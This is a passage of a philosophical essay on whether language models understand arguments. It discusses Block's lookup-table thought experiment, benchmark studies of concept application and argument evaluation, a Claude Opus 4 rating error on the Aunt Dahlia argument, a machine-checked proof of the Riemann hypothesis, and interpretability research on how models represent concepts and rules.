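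The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Henk de Regt argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter stays up when they don't. The feeling also comes and goes, whereas Pigden presumably still understands the Aunt Dahlia argument when he is asleep. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can reply that he need only be capable of the experience. But then the experience has to contribute something that the abilities don't, and it isn't obvious what that would be for a three-line argument.

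### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block gave a reason for doubting behavioural tests that doesn't depend on consciousness. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one of them responds sensibly throughout. The list is very long but finite, and the programmers store it in a very simple machine.

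When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It does nothing else. The programmers could base the replies on a particular character; Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

This machine gives a good answer when someone asks what follows if most of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, because a programmer thought of the question and wrote the answer down. It would pass all six of Hills's tasks. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence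 that he is good at chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He allows that Martians who reasoned by methods quite different from ours could be as intelligent as we are. He rules out only processes like looking up replies in a table, and admits that he can't say exactly what richer kind of processing is needed for intelligence.

The table would be too large to exist. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that if each message had at most 500 characters and used mostly common words, the machine would need stored replies to about 10<sup>367</sup> different opening messages. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>185</sup> of the smallest units of volume that physicists use. A table for conversations of fifty exchanges would need more than 10<sup>17,000</sup>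 entries.

This limits what we can infer about real systems from Block's example, but it doesn't refute him, because he needs the machine to be possible only in principle to show that good behaviour and intelligence are different things. If we allow a thousand possible names for each of the three people in the Aunt Dahlia argument, a thousand things that Bertie might have to do, and five words in place of "all", we get five trillion short arguments, or about 70 for every weight in a model with 70 billion weights. A model that answers correctly across the whole range can't be looking up each answer, so it must have learned something general.

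A general method can still be shallow. A program could ignore the names and answer "valid" or "invalid" by checking whether the second premise contains "all". That would cover most of the five trillion cases without any grasp of belief or truth, though it would fail if the premise said "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs about horses are true". Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot ELIZA worked similarly. It ranked keywords, so anyone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" got one of its stock replies about fathers, and it fooled some people for a while. McDermott points out that nobody has come close to passing a serious test by combining such tricks, and that a collection large enough to succeed might amount to real research on language and reasoning.

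Beckmann and Queloz think that a single model stores some passages word for word, uses crude rules of thumb for other things, and also has more general mechanisms. If so, we have to ask which of these produced a particular answer. The more a question differs from anything in the training data, the less likely it is that memory or a crude rule would get it right.

McDermott also disputes Block's verdict on the table itself. Programmers can often speed up a program by computing its results in advance and storing them. In principle, doing this to a program that modelled a whole human mind would produce Block's table. McDermott sees no reason to grant the original program mental states and deny them to the faster version. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to Block for a different reason. It claims that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, so we don't need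 to look inside. Most people still share Block's intuition that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. One can accept that intuition and also think that a model's behaviour on new problems is good evidence of understanding, because a real model is too small to store the table.

### Why a summary is weak evidence

A language model can summarise a paper in several simple ways. It can look for cue words. Philosophers tend to announce what they are doing, so a sentence that begins "I argue that" usually contains the main claim, and one that begins "therefore" usually contains a conclusion. The model can also rely on sentences in prominent places, since the abstract often summarises the paper already and the first sentence of a paragraph often gives its topic. A system that collected these sentences and changed some of the words could produce a decent summary of many papers.

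A model has a further shortcut when the argument is famous, because its training data may contain other people's summaries of it in textbooks, lecture notes and reviews. A model that draws on these is in much the same position as Jones with the grandmasters. Its summary shows that somebody understood the argument, but may not show that the model did.

On all of these accounts of understanding, something that doesn't understand an argument could still summarise it in these ways. It would not need to apply the argument to a new case, which Hills requires for understanding, or to rebuild it from a compact rule, adjust a representation of it, defend it against an objection or have any conscious experience. A good summary is therefore likely whether or not the summariser understands the argument, and should hardly change our opinion about whether it does. A bad summary is somewhat more informative,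 though even a person who understands an argument may summarise it carelessly.

Some summaries are better evidence of understanding than others. Suppose a new paper has no abstract and opens with an opponent's reasoning: "Neither premise says what anyone ought to do. Therefore, no duty can follow from them." The author spends the next ten pages showing where this goes wrong, without writing "I argue that". A summariser who relied on cue words would report the opponent's conclusion as the author's. To get it right, a summariser would have to work out which claims the author accepts and how they bear on one another. A summariser who also identified a premise that the argument needs but the paper never states would be exercising Hills's fifth ability, because they would have had to supply a reason that the source left out.

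## How well models do on tests of argument understanding

A summariser who supplies a premise the paper never states is doing more than copying. Researchers have now tested this skill directly, along with applying a concept and judging an objection. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains why people use such tests on one another. We seldom have time to watch someone deal with a subject for years, so we ask them to summarise the principle or to answer a counterfactual or a hard case. A good answer suggests they will also handle cases we haven't tried. Whether a model's good answer suggests the same depends on how models go wrong.

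### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

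There were three kinds of task. In classification, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to produce an instance that met certain conditions, such as a game in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do). In editing, it had to make an example fit the concept or stop fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

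| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 27.5% | 23.5% | 33% |
| Generate | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper's classification failure rate of 0.55 is twice the actual error rate. The researchers doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing, since a model that guessed would get half of those questions right. The table uses the error rate before doubling.

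In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and afterwards seemed to recognise that they didn't. The researchers call such failures potemkins, after the villages that were supposedly only facades.

A model could misunderstand a concept such as rhyme and still apply it consistently. To test for consistency, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether that item was an instance of it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Some models therefore had no stable idea of the concept, whether correct or mistaken.

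### Whether models fail as people do

A person's correct definition of a concept is good evidence that they understand it, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and write haikus that are wrong in the same way.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept gives 1 to every valid use of it and 0 to every invalid one, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of questions such that, for any interpretation *f* that a person might have,

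if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who gets the keystone questions right must have the correct interpretation. But a model might have an interpretation that no person would have, which agrees with the correct one on the keystone questions and differs elsewhere. The researchers conclude that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do.

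A test of argument understanding could work even for a model that fails in very strange ways, as long as those failures show up on the test. But we can't assume they will, because the test was designed to catch human mistakes. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) similarly argues that a model's scores on school exams, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires don't by themselves show that it has the traits these tests measure in people.

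A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show how large the gap between knowing a definition and applying it would be for people. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and its guess is that people would fail less often. It also accuses the researchers of inflating their figures by doubling them, and halves the rates for all three tasks. But the researchers had doubled only the classification rate, so models did fail 40 per cent of the generation and editing questions.

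Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection and repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone, which required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, compare models with students in another subject, school mathematics. Its topics have a known order, in which multiplication depends on addition and quadratic equations depend on linear ones. The researchers gave eight models questions that 18,066 students had worked on, and checked whether each correct answer came from a student or model that had also answered all the prerequisite questions correctly. This was so for 72.7 per cent of the students' correct answers, 48.2 per cent of the best model's (a version of Qwen3) and 31.1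 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Yet the Qwen3 model got 92.5 per cent of all the questions right, compared with 79.6 per cent for the students.

The comparison is imperfect. A model labelled the concepts in each question, and a manual check of 400 questions found 79.3 per cent of its labels correct, although the gap was about as large on the checked questions alone. Each student had also attempted only some of the questions, which may favour the students, because it is easier to get every prerequisite right when there are few of them. Still, models seem to fail basic questions after passing advanced ones more often than people do. If so, a model that explains the Aunt Dahlia argument well might still get "most" wrong, while a person who explained it as well almost certainly wouldn't.

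### Newer models

The models in the Potemkin study are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current ones. Related tests suggest that the gap has narrowed. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), 15 models responded to 400 scenarios about what people's rights amount to in their actual circumstances. A judge scored how well each model understood the situation and how well it reasoned about what the situation permitted. Every model scored lower on the reasoning, by 24 per cent on average but by only 5 per cent for the strongest, GPT-6.1-sol.

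Recognising a right answer can also be easier than supplying one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judged whether an answer was acceptable with how well they listed the acceptable answers. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored over 0.9 for judging, but their scores for listing were lower by 0.26 and 0.08 respectively. On programming problems, the gap was large for both models. The models had their reasoning turned off, which probably made listing harder.

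Judging can also be hard for models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models noticed when a term was used in the wrong context, but when the context was right, they couldn't reliably tell good definitions from bad ones and rejected some correct definitions.

In the most recent figures, from *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4 per cent of questions right at its highest effort setting, but was reliably right across a whole family of related questions only 73.7 per cent of the time. At low effort, this measure of consistency was 65.5 per cent, about double the 32.4 per cent of its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Consistency is improving quickly, but a current model that answers one question correctly may still get variations of it wrong.

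### Supplying the premises an argument leaves out

People leave much of an argument unsaid. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper debates and other sources. Models wrote more than half of them. The researchers built a system that reconstructs an argument by listing its conclusion and all its premises, stated or not. The reconstructions averaged about eight premises, of which about 41 per cent were unstated. In arguments from a 2010 debating handbook, the figure was 52 per cent.

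The percentage depends on GPT-5.2's decisions about which premises counted as implicit, and on how one reconstructs an argument. When an argument gave strong but inconclusive reasons, the system made it valid by adding a premise such as "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". People rarely state such premises, so adding them raises the number of implicit premises.

Ryu and colleagues checked whether each reconstruction was valid by having a model translate it into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words like "all", "some" and "not". A SAT solver program then looked for a way to make all the premises true and the conclusion false. If there was none, the reconstruction was valid. Mistakes could come from the translation but not from the solver's logic, so an expert checked 209 translations and found 99.0 per cent of them correct.

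GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting produced logically valid reconstructions of arguments 80.8 per cent of the time when simply asked for them, compared with 51.7 per cent when it didn't reason first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced them about 60 per cent of the time either way. Even at GPT-5.2's highest setting, the conclusion didn't follow from the premises in about a fifth of cases, although the task allowed the model to add missing premises.

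A reconstruction of an argument has to be faithful as well as valid, because adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" makes any argument valid. Ryu and colleagues divided faithfulness into accuracy (the premises match what the author meant), completeness (no essential premise is missing) and parsimony (no premise is unnecessary). A model compared pairs of reconstructions by these criteria, and an expert who reviewed 120 of its verdicts agreed with 89.2 per cent of them.

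Their own system reached 100 per cent validity by sending faulty reconstructions back for revision until they passed. An older system also reached 100 per cent, but it won only 21.4 per cent of the faithfulness comparisons against the new system, excluding ties. It had forced 80.6 per cent of inductive arguments, which generalise from cases, into a deductive form. GPT-5.2's best reconstructions won 48.8 per cent, so they were about as faithful as the new system's. These win rates measure relative faithfulness, not the share of reconstructions that were faithful.

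The Aunt Dahlia argument shows why the two checks can pull apart. First-order logic makes general claims about things, so the natural translation treats her belief as a thing, which we can call *m*:

1. Believes(Dahlia, *m*)
2. For every *x*, if Believes(Dahlia, *x*), then True(*x*)
3. So True(*m*)

This argument is valid, but it concludes only that a certain belief is true. Deriving Bertie's duty requires the further premise that if *m* is true, Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and adding that premise would concede the point to Pigden. The argument then passes the validity check, but whether Nelson is committed to the added premise is a question of faithfulness, which the solver can't determine.

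Training on reconstructed arguments also seems to help models judge arguments. When Ryu and colleagues trained a small model on their reconstructions before training it to assess legal arguments, its score on that task rose from 47.2 to 58.5 out of 100.

### Judging how good an argument is

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 older datasets into 46 tasks and tested 11 models. The tasks covered finding arguments in a text, identifying their perspective, assessing their quality, analysing their reasoning and writing new ones. GPT-4.1 did best overall. With a few worked examples in its prompt, it scored 0.664 on perspective, 0.597 on finding arguments, 0.560 on reasoning and 0.477 on quality, where 1 is perfect. Its score of 0.865 for writing arguments isn't comparable because it measures only how similar the text is to a reference answer.

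Some smaller models did even worse on reasoning than on quality. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on reasoning but only slightly better on quality, which is part of why Ajjour and colleagues consider quality the hardest skill. Five of the nine quality tasks had only two possible answers, such as whether one argument is better or worse than another, so a score below 0.5 is unimpressive.

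The labels may explain some of the difficulty. People often disagree about whether an argument's quality is "medium" or "high", and a model can't reliably match a label that another person might not have chosen. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, and most of the other models tested were small.

Cooper and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by asking narrower questions. For example, they ask how much a particular objection damages a particular argument for utilitarianism, rather than whether utilitarianism is true. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. The ratings run from 0 to 1. Centrality measures how badly the text would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying them gives the share of the text's case that the critique removes.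 The main rater gave one critique of approval voting 0.5 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, so it removes about a third of the case. Separate ratings cover whether the critique says true things, whether it is clear and how much of it is padding.

Four of the researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. Only three large disagreements remained among all the raters. In one case, they largely agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. This supports the idea that people can judge a philosophical argument without first settling the question it addresses.

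Cooper and colleagues scored each model by comparing its rankings of critiques of the same text with the main rater's. If a model ranks the worse of two critiques higher, its loss is the difference between their expert ratings. If it rates them equally, its loss is half that difference. Guessing gave an average loss of 0.173. GPT-5 had the lowest loss, at 0.080, while Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090 and Claude Opus 4 had 0.099. Stronger models generally did better, but letting a model think at length first made little difference. The researchers suspect that developers train such thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy.

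The scores may somewhat overstate how well the models understand arguments. Models wrote many of the weak critiques, while the researchers' long critiques were nearly always strong, so a model could score fairly well by responding to style.

### Claude Opus 4 and Aunt Dahlia

Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest mistakes in this dataset when rating a critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. According to the critique, the argument is valid but doesn't get from "is" to "ought", because the belief premise already contains an "ought".

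Opus 4 began by restating the argument accurately. It wrote that the first premise describes what someone believes, the second is about whether her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is a moral claim. It also restated the critique accurately and gave it 1.0 for centrality, as all three researchers had. That score is correct because the argument would fail to do what its author wants if the belief premise were a moral claim.

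The model then scored the critique 0.9 for strength, where the researchers gave 0, 0 and 0.1, and 1.0 for correctness, where they gave 0.2, 0 and 0. Its overall score was 0.9. According to its explanation, the premise is "grammatically descriptive" but "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". The explanation called this a well-known fallacy.

Opus 4 mistook a report that someone thought something ought to be done for a claim that it ought to be done. A reader would make the same mistake by taking a historian who wrote that the Victorians thought wives ought to obey their husbands to be telling wives to obey.

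The restatement would have passed as a good summary, and a reader who saw only that would probably have assumed that Opus 4 understood the argument. But Opus 4 lacked the ability to test the argument, which the summary didn't require. One error can't show how often this happens, but the researchers call it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without thinking very much. They add that worked examples in the prompt prevent some of these failures.

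Unlike GPT-4o's failed rhymes, this is a mistake a first-year philosophy student might make. Mancoridis and colleagues worry about models failing in ways no person would, and this case doesn't fit that pattern. An ordinary exam question about the two critiques would have exposed the mistake.

Opus 4 was released in May 2025, and several generations of stronger models have followed. The newest model in the ranking by Cooper and colleagues is GPT-5, so the ranking doesn't show how current models would do. A current model might well reject the bad critique, but the example and the experts' ratings have been public since September 2025 and may be in its training data, so this would be weak evidence of understanding. A fairer test would use a new argument with the same structure.

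*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two scored near chance and one below it. Choosing between proposals also requires judging which research will prove useful, so a model could do badly at it and still be good at spotting a faulty inference.

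### What a machine-checked proof shows

These results look odd beside what models achieved in mathematics in late 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026)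 that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Lean also checks every step of such a proof against a fixed set of rules, much as the man in Searle's Chinese room compares shapes, and nobody thinks that Lean understands the Riemann hypothesis. If confirming that each step follows from earlier ones were enough to understand an argument, Lean would understand proofs better than any mathematician.

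Finding a proof, unlike checking one, requires choosing at each point among many steps that the rules allow, almost none of which lead to the conclusion. With just ten options at each point, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> ways to take a hundred steps. Whatever finds a long proof must pick out steps that help to support the conclusion, which is a large part of what people mean by understanding an argument. Claude couldn't have looked up the answer, as Block's machine would, because no one had written a proof before. Cue words and other people's summaries wouldn't have helped either.

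In Zvi Mowshowitz's account, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That guidance makes it harder to tell how much of the understanding was Claude's. A proof checker such as Lean can also reduce how much a model has to work out itself, because the model can propose a step, have it rejected and try another without first working out which steps are valid. But a rejection shows only that one step failed. The model still has to come up with a better one, and there are too many options for it to do that by luck.

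The proof is therefore strong evidence that Claude can work out what supports what, at least in mathematics and with these aids. It is weaker evidence that Claude could explain the proof. No one can take in 17 million lines, and a system might produce them without having a compact idea of why the theorem is true. A version posted on 25 November has 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original. Michael Rubinstein checked both versions by computer and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they passed. On Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression, whoever or whatever found the shorter version has probably understood more, provided it can also rebuild the details and answer questions about them. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and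 applying one's reasons to similar cases is one of the abilities Hills lists.

It would be a mistake to infer that a model this good at proofs must also be good at philosophical arguments. Lean can check the Aunt Dahlia argument easily. Unlike first-order logic, it allows general claims about propositions themselves, so it doesn't need the extra premise about truth:

1. Dahlia believes *p*
2. For every proposition *q*, if Dahlia believes *q*, then *q*
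3. So *p*

The proof takes one step, applying the second premise to *p*. The two critiques disagree, but both accept that the argument is valid, as did Opus 4. Opus 4 misidentified which premise makes a moral claim, and Lean has no rule for deciding that.

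## What the inside of a model shows about understanding

Claude Opus 4 restated the Aunt Dahlia argument accurately before misjudging it. A model that judged the argument correctly could have written the same restatement, but it would have used a different internal process. Further questions can help to tell the two models apart, but a developer may have trained a model on those questions too. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the process directly, in a field called mechanistic interpretability.

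*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers first asked whether a model encodes some property, then asked which components cause a behaviour, and now ask what algorithm connects the input to the output. The last question matters most here, because recalling somebody else's summary and working out what follows from the premises are different algorithms.

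Beckmann and Queloz assume that understanding something means grasping connections, and they sort the findings into three tiers. In conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects things with facts about them, and may keep track as those facts change. In principled understanding, it connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

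### One feature for many descriptions

At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in this space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version:

*h* = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>n</sub>

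Here *h* is the internal state and each *c* is the vector for one concept. For a sentence about the tall, pyramid-shaped Matterhorn, the sum might include vectors for tallness, pyramids and mountains.

A model seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so the same neurons help represent many concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal state from a much longer list of features while using only a few of them at a time. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. That feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, but only weakly to similar bridges, so it was not a general feature for bridges or landmarks.

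Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually said it had none, but now it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature affects what the model writes, although such an extreme setting doesn't show how much it contributes in ordinary use. In 2025, Tarng and colleagues described an eye feature that responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to computer code that draws eyes. But Heap and colleagues gave a reason for caution the same year, showing that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from untrained networks with random weights.

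A reader of the Aunt Dahlia argument needs this kind of concept to recognise that "she is never wrong" and "all of her beliefs are true" make the same claim. The model must also record who believes what about whom, because "Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry" and "Bertie believes that Dahlia ought to marry" contain the same concepts, and simply adding concepts together loses their order. Millière and Buckner describe evidence from 2023 that language models do something like this by adding matching "binding ID" vectors to an entity and its attributes.

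### A board the model never saw

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on such lists without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training. That opening accounts for a quarter of all possible games.

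Li and colleagues trained probes, like those used to look for truth, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The most accurate probe misread 1.7 per cent of squares. The researchers then altered the internal activity to match a different board, and the model produced moves that were legal on that board.

These probes were small neural networks, so they may have worked out part of the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate model that doesn't explicitly represent jet streams. A clever enough program could find jet streams in its output, but that wouldn't show that the climate model understands them. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, weakened this objection by looking for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black",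 "white" and "empty". Linear probes, which only add up the model's numbers with fixed weights, could then read the whole board almost perfectly. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar boards inside larger and newer language models.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its internal board and then using it to predict legal moves. The updating seems untidy, since other researchers have found many local rules, such as one that changes particular squares only when someone plays A4 next to certain discs. Some neurons track how far the game has gone and favour edge squares late on. Nanda and colleagues also found that the model relied less on its board in the last few moves, perhaps because simple rules of thumb were good enough by then.

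Following a philosophy paper also requires tracking changes, such as when an author sets out an opponent's reasoning and then rejects it. Othello-GPT shows that a model can learn this kind of tracking from training on sequences alone, at least for a board of 64 squares with fixed rules.

### From memorised sums to a rule

In the example of principled understanding, also from 2023, Nanda and a different group of colleagues built a very small network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. They trained it on only some of the 12,769 possible sums.

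At first it memorised the training sums and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right too. When Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, they found that the network was turning each number into an angle on a circle and adding the angles. It then scored every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* with, in effect,

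score of *c* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113),

where *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round a given circle. The network used five circles, but two are enough to show why it needed more than one. The table gives the scores for 55 + 71 if *k* is 1 on the slow circle and 20 on the fast one.

| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
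| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the fast circle barely separates 13 from 30. Together they clearly favour 13.

To see how the change happened, the researchers switched off the parts of the network that did this calculation and, separately, everything else. They found that the network had memorised the sums first and then gradually built the rule. Training also penalised large weights, and this penalty eventually removed the memorised answers. Performance on new sums became perfect only during this removal, after the rule was in place. For a while the network contained a correct general method but still got new sums wrong, so a test of its answers alone would have underestimated it.

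This fits Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding as compression, since one short method replaces thousands of stored answers. Beckmann and Queloz think this method also lets the network draw similar conclusions from similar reasons, which Hills requires for understanding. But the network can only output numbers. It can't explain why adding angles works or follow someone else's explanation, so it has at most part of what Hills means by understanding.

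### Several mechanisms at once

Large models rarely rely on a single rule. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is about 92, while others compute that it ends in 5 or in 95. Combining these results gives 95. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, so an answer may depend mostly on a principle, mostly on a surface cue, or on both.

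In 2025, Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by distinguishing weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory, but left logical reasoning and answers about a text in the context largely intact. If a model without those weights could still vary and test a famous argument, such as the Aunt Dahlia argument, it would probably not be relying on remembered commentary.

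Mechanisms can also interfere with one another. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) found components that process syllogisms by their form, regardless of their subject. They also found that some of the model's attention heads bring in common-sense knowledge, which partly contaminates the result.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used 1,280 syllogisms to measure how the plausibility of a conclusion affects a model's judgement of validity. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights recognised every valid syllogism when the conclusion was plausible, but only 61 per cent when it was implausible.

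To find out why, they took the model's average internal state when it answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid". This gave them a direction for validity, and they found one for plausibility in the same way. In their two main models, the similarity between the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between validity and either harmlessness or a relation between categories was always close to 0. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction could also reverse the model's verdict on whether an argument was valid.

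A model with this overlap might call the Aunt Dahlia argument invalid just because its training favours the view that no "ought" follows from an "is". Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect the overlap arises because most valid arguments in the training texts also have true premises.

People judge syllogisms with a similar bias. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot. Models may be able to do some of this too, because reasoning step by step raised the Qwen model's figure for valid arguments with implausible conclusions from 61 to 93 per cent. However, the two directions stayed about as similar, so the reasoning seems to have improved the model's judgements without removing the overlap.

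### Information that a model may not use

A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's answers. Millière and Buckner therefore require that a model use the information as well as carry it, as Herrmann and Levinstein do for beliefs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what the presence of information in a network shows.

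Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not "cabinet". A probe can read from a model's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. When researchers erased that information, the model became worse at choosing the verb, so it had been using the information. Millière and Buckner also propose a test for mistakes. If a model chooses the wrong verb and the probe shows that it has represented a singular subject as plural, or the reverse, a researcher can correct that representation and see whether the verb changes.

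These interventions, which the studies of Othello-GPT and of syllogisms both include, are a good reply to the worry about unused information. They don't answer the worry that findings from small models may not carry over to larger ones. *A Implies B* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives that worry some support. It compared three language models of 7 to 27 billion weights with tiny networks trained only on the same logic problems. The tiny networks were almost always right, but they mixed together steps that the larger models handled in separate parts. Anthropic's researchers have since traced mechanisms in Claude 3.5 for tasks such as planning a poem and suggesting a diagnosis, so the methods are no longer limited to toy models.

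Modular addition is also very different from a philosophical argument. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which requires finding a new principle on the spot. The network that adds by angles has only the crystallised kind. Understanding an unfamiliar paper takes some of the fluid kind, which they think language models are usually worse at. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 suggest that the strongest models have improved a good deal, but the proofs alone don't show which internal mechanisms produced them.

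### Which premise supports which step

Hong and colleagues studied a task that is closer to argument than modular sums are. In one of their problems, "A or B" implies C, and D implies E. A and D are true, B is false, and the question is whether C is true. The model has to pick out the rule about C and the fact about A, and ignore the rest.

The larger models did this with four groups of attention heads. One group found the relevant rule, another carried information about it forward, a third found the relevant fact and a fourth selected the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, one of the rule-finding heads put over 85 per cent of its attention on the conclusion of the right rule. To check that these heads mattered, the researchers ran the same problem with a question about E and copied the heads' activity into the run about C. This pushed the model towards the answer to the question about E.

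These heads did little until the model reached the question. A request for a summary doesn't include the question of whether C is true, so a model might be able to work out which premise supports a conclusion and still write its summary without doing so.

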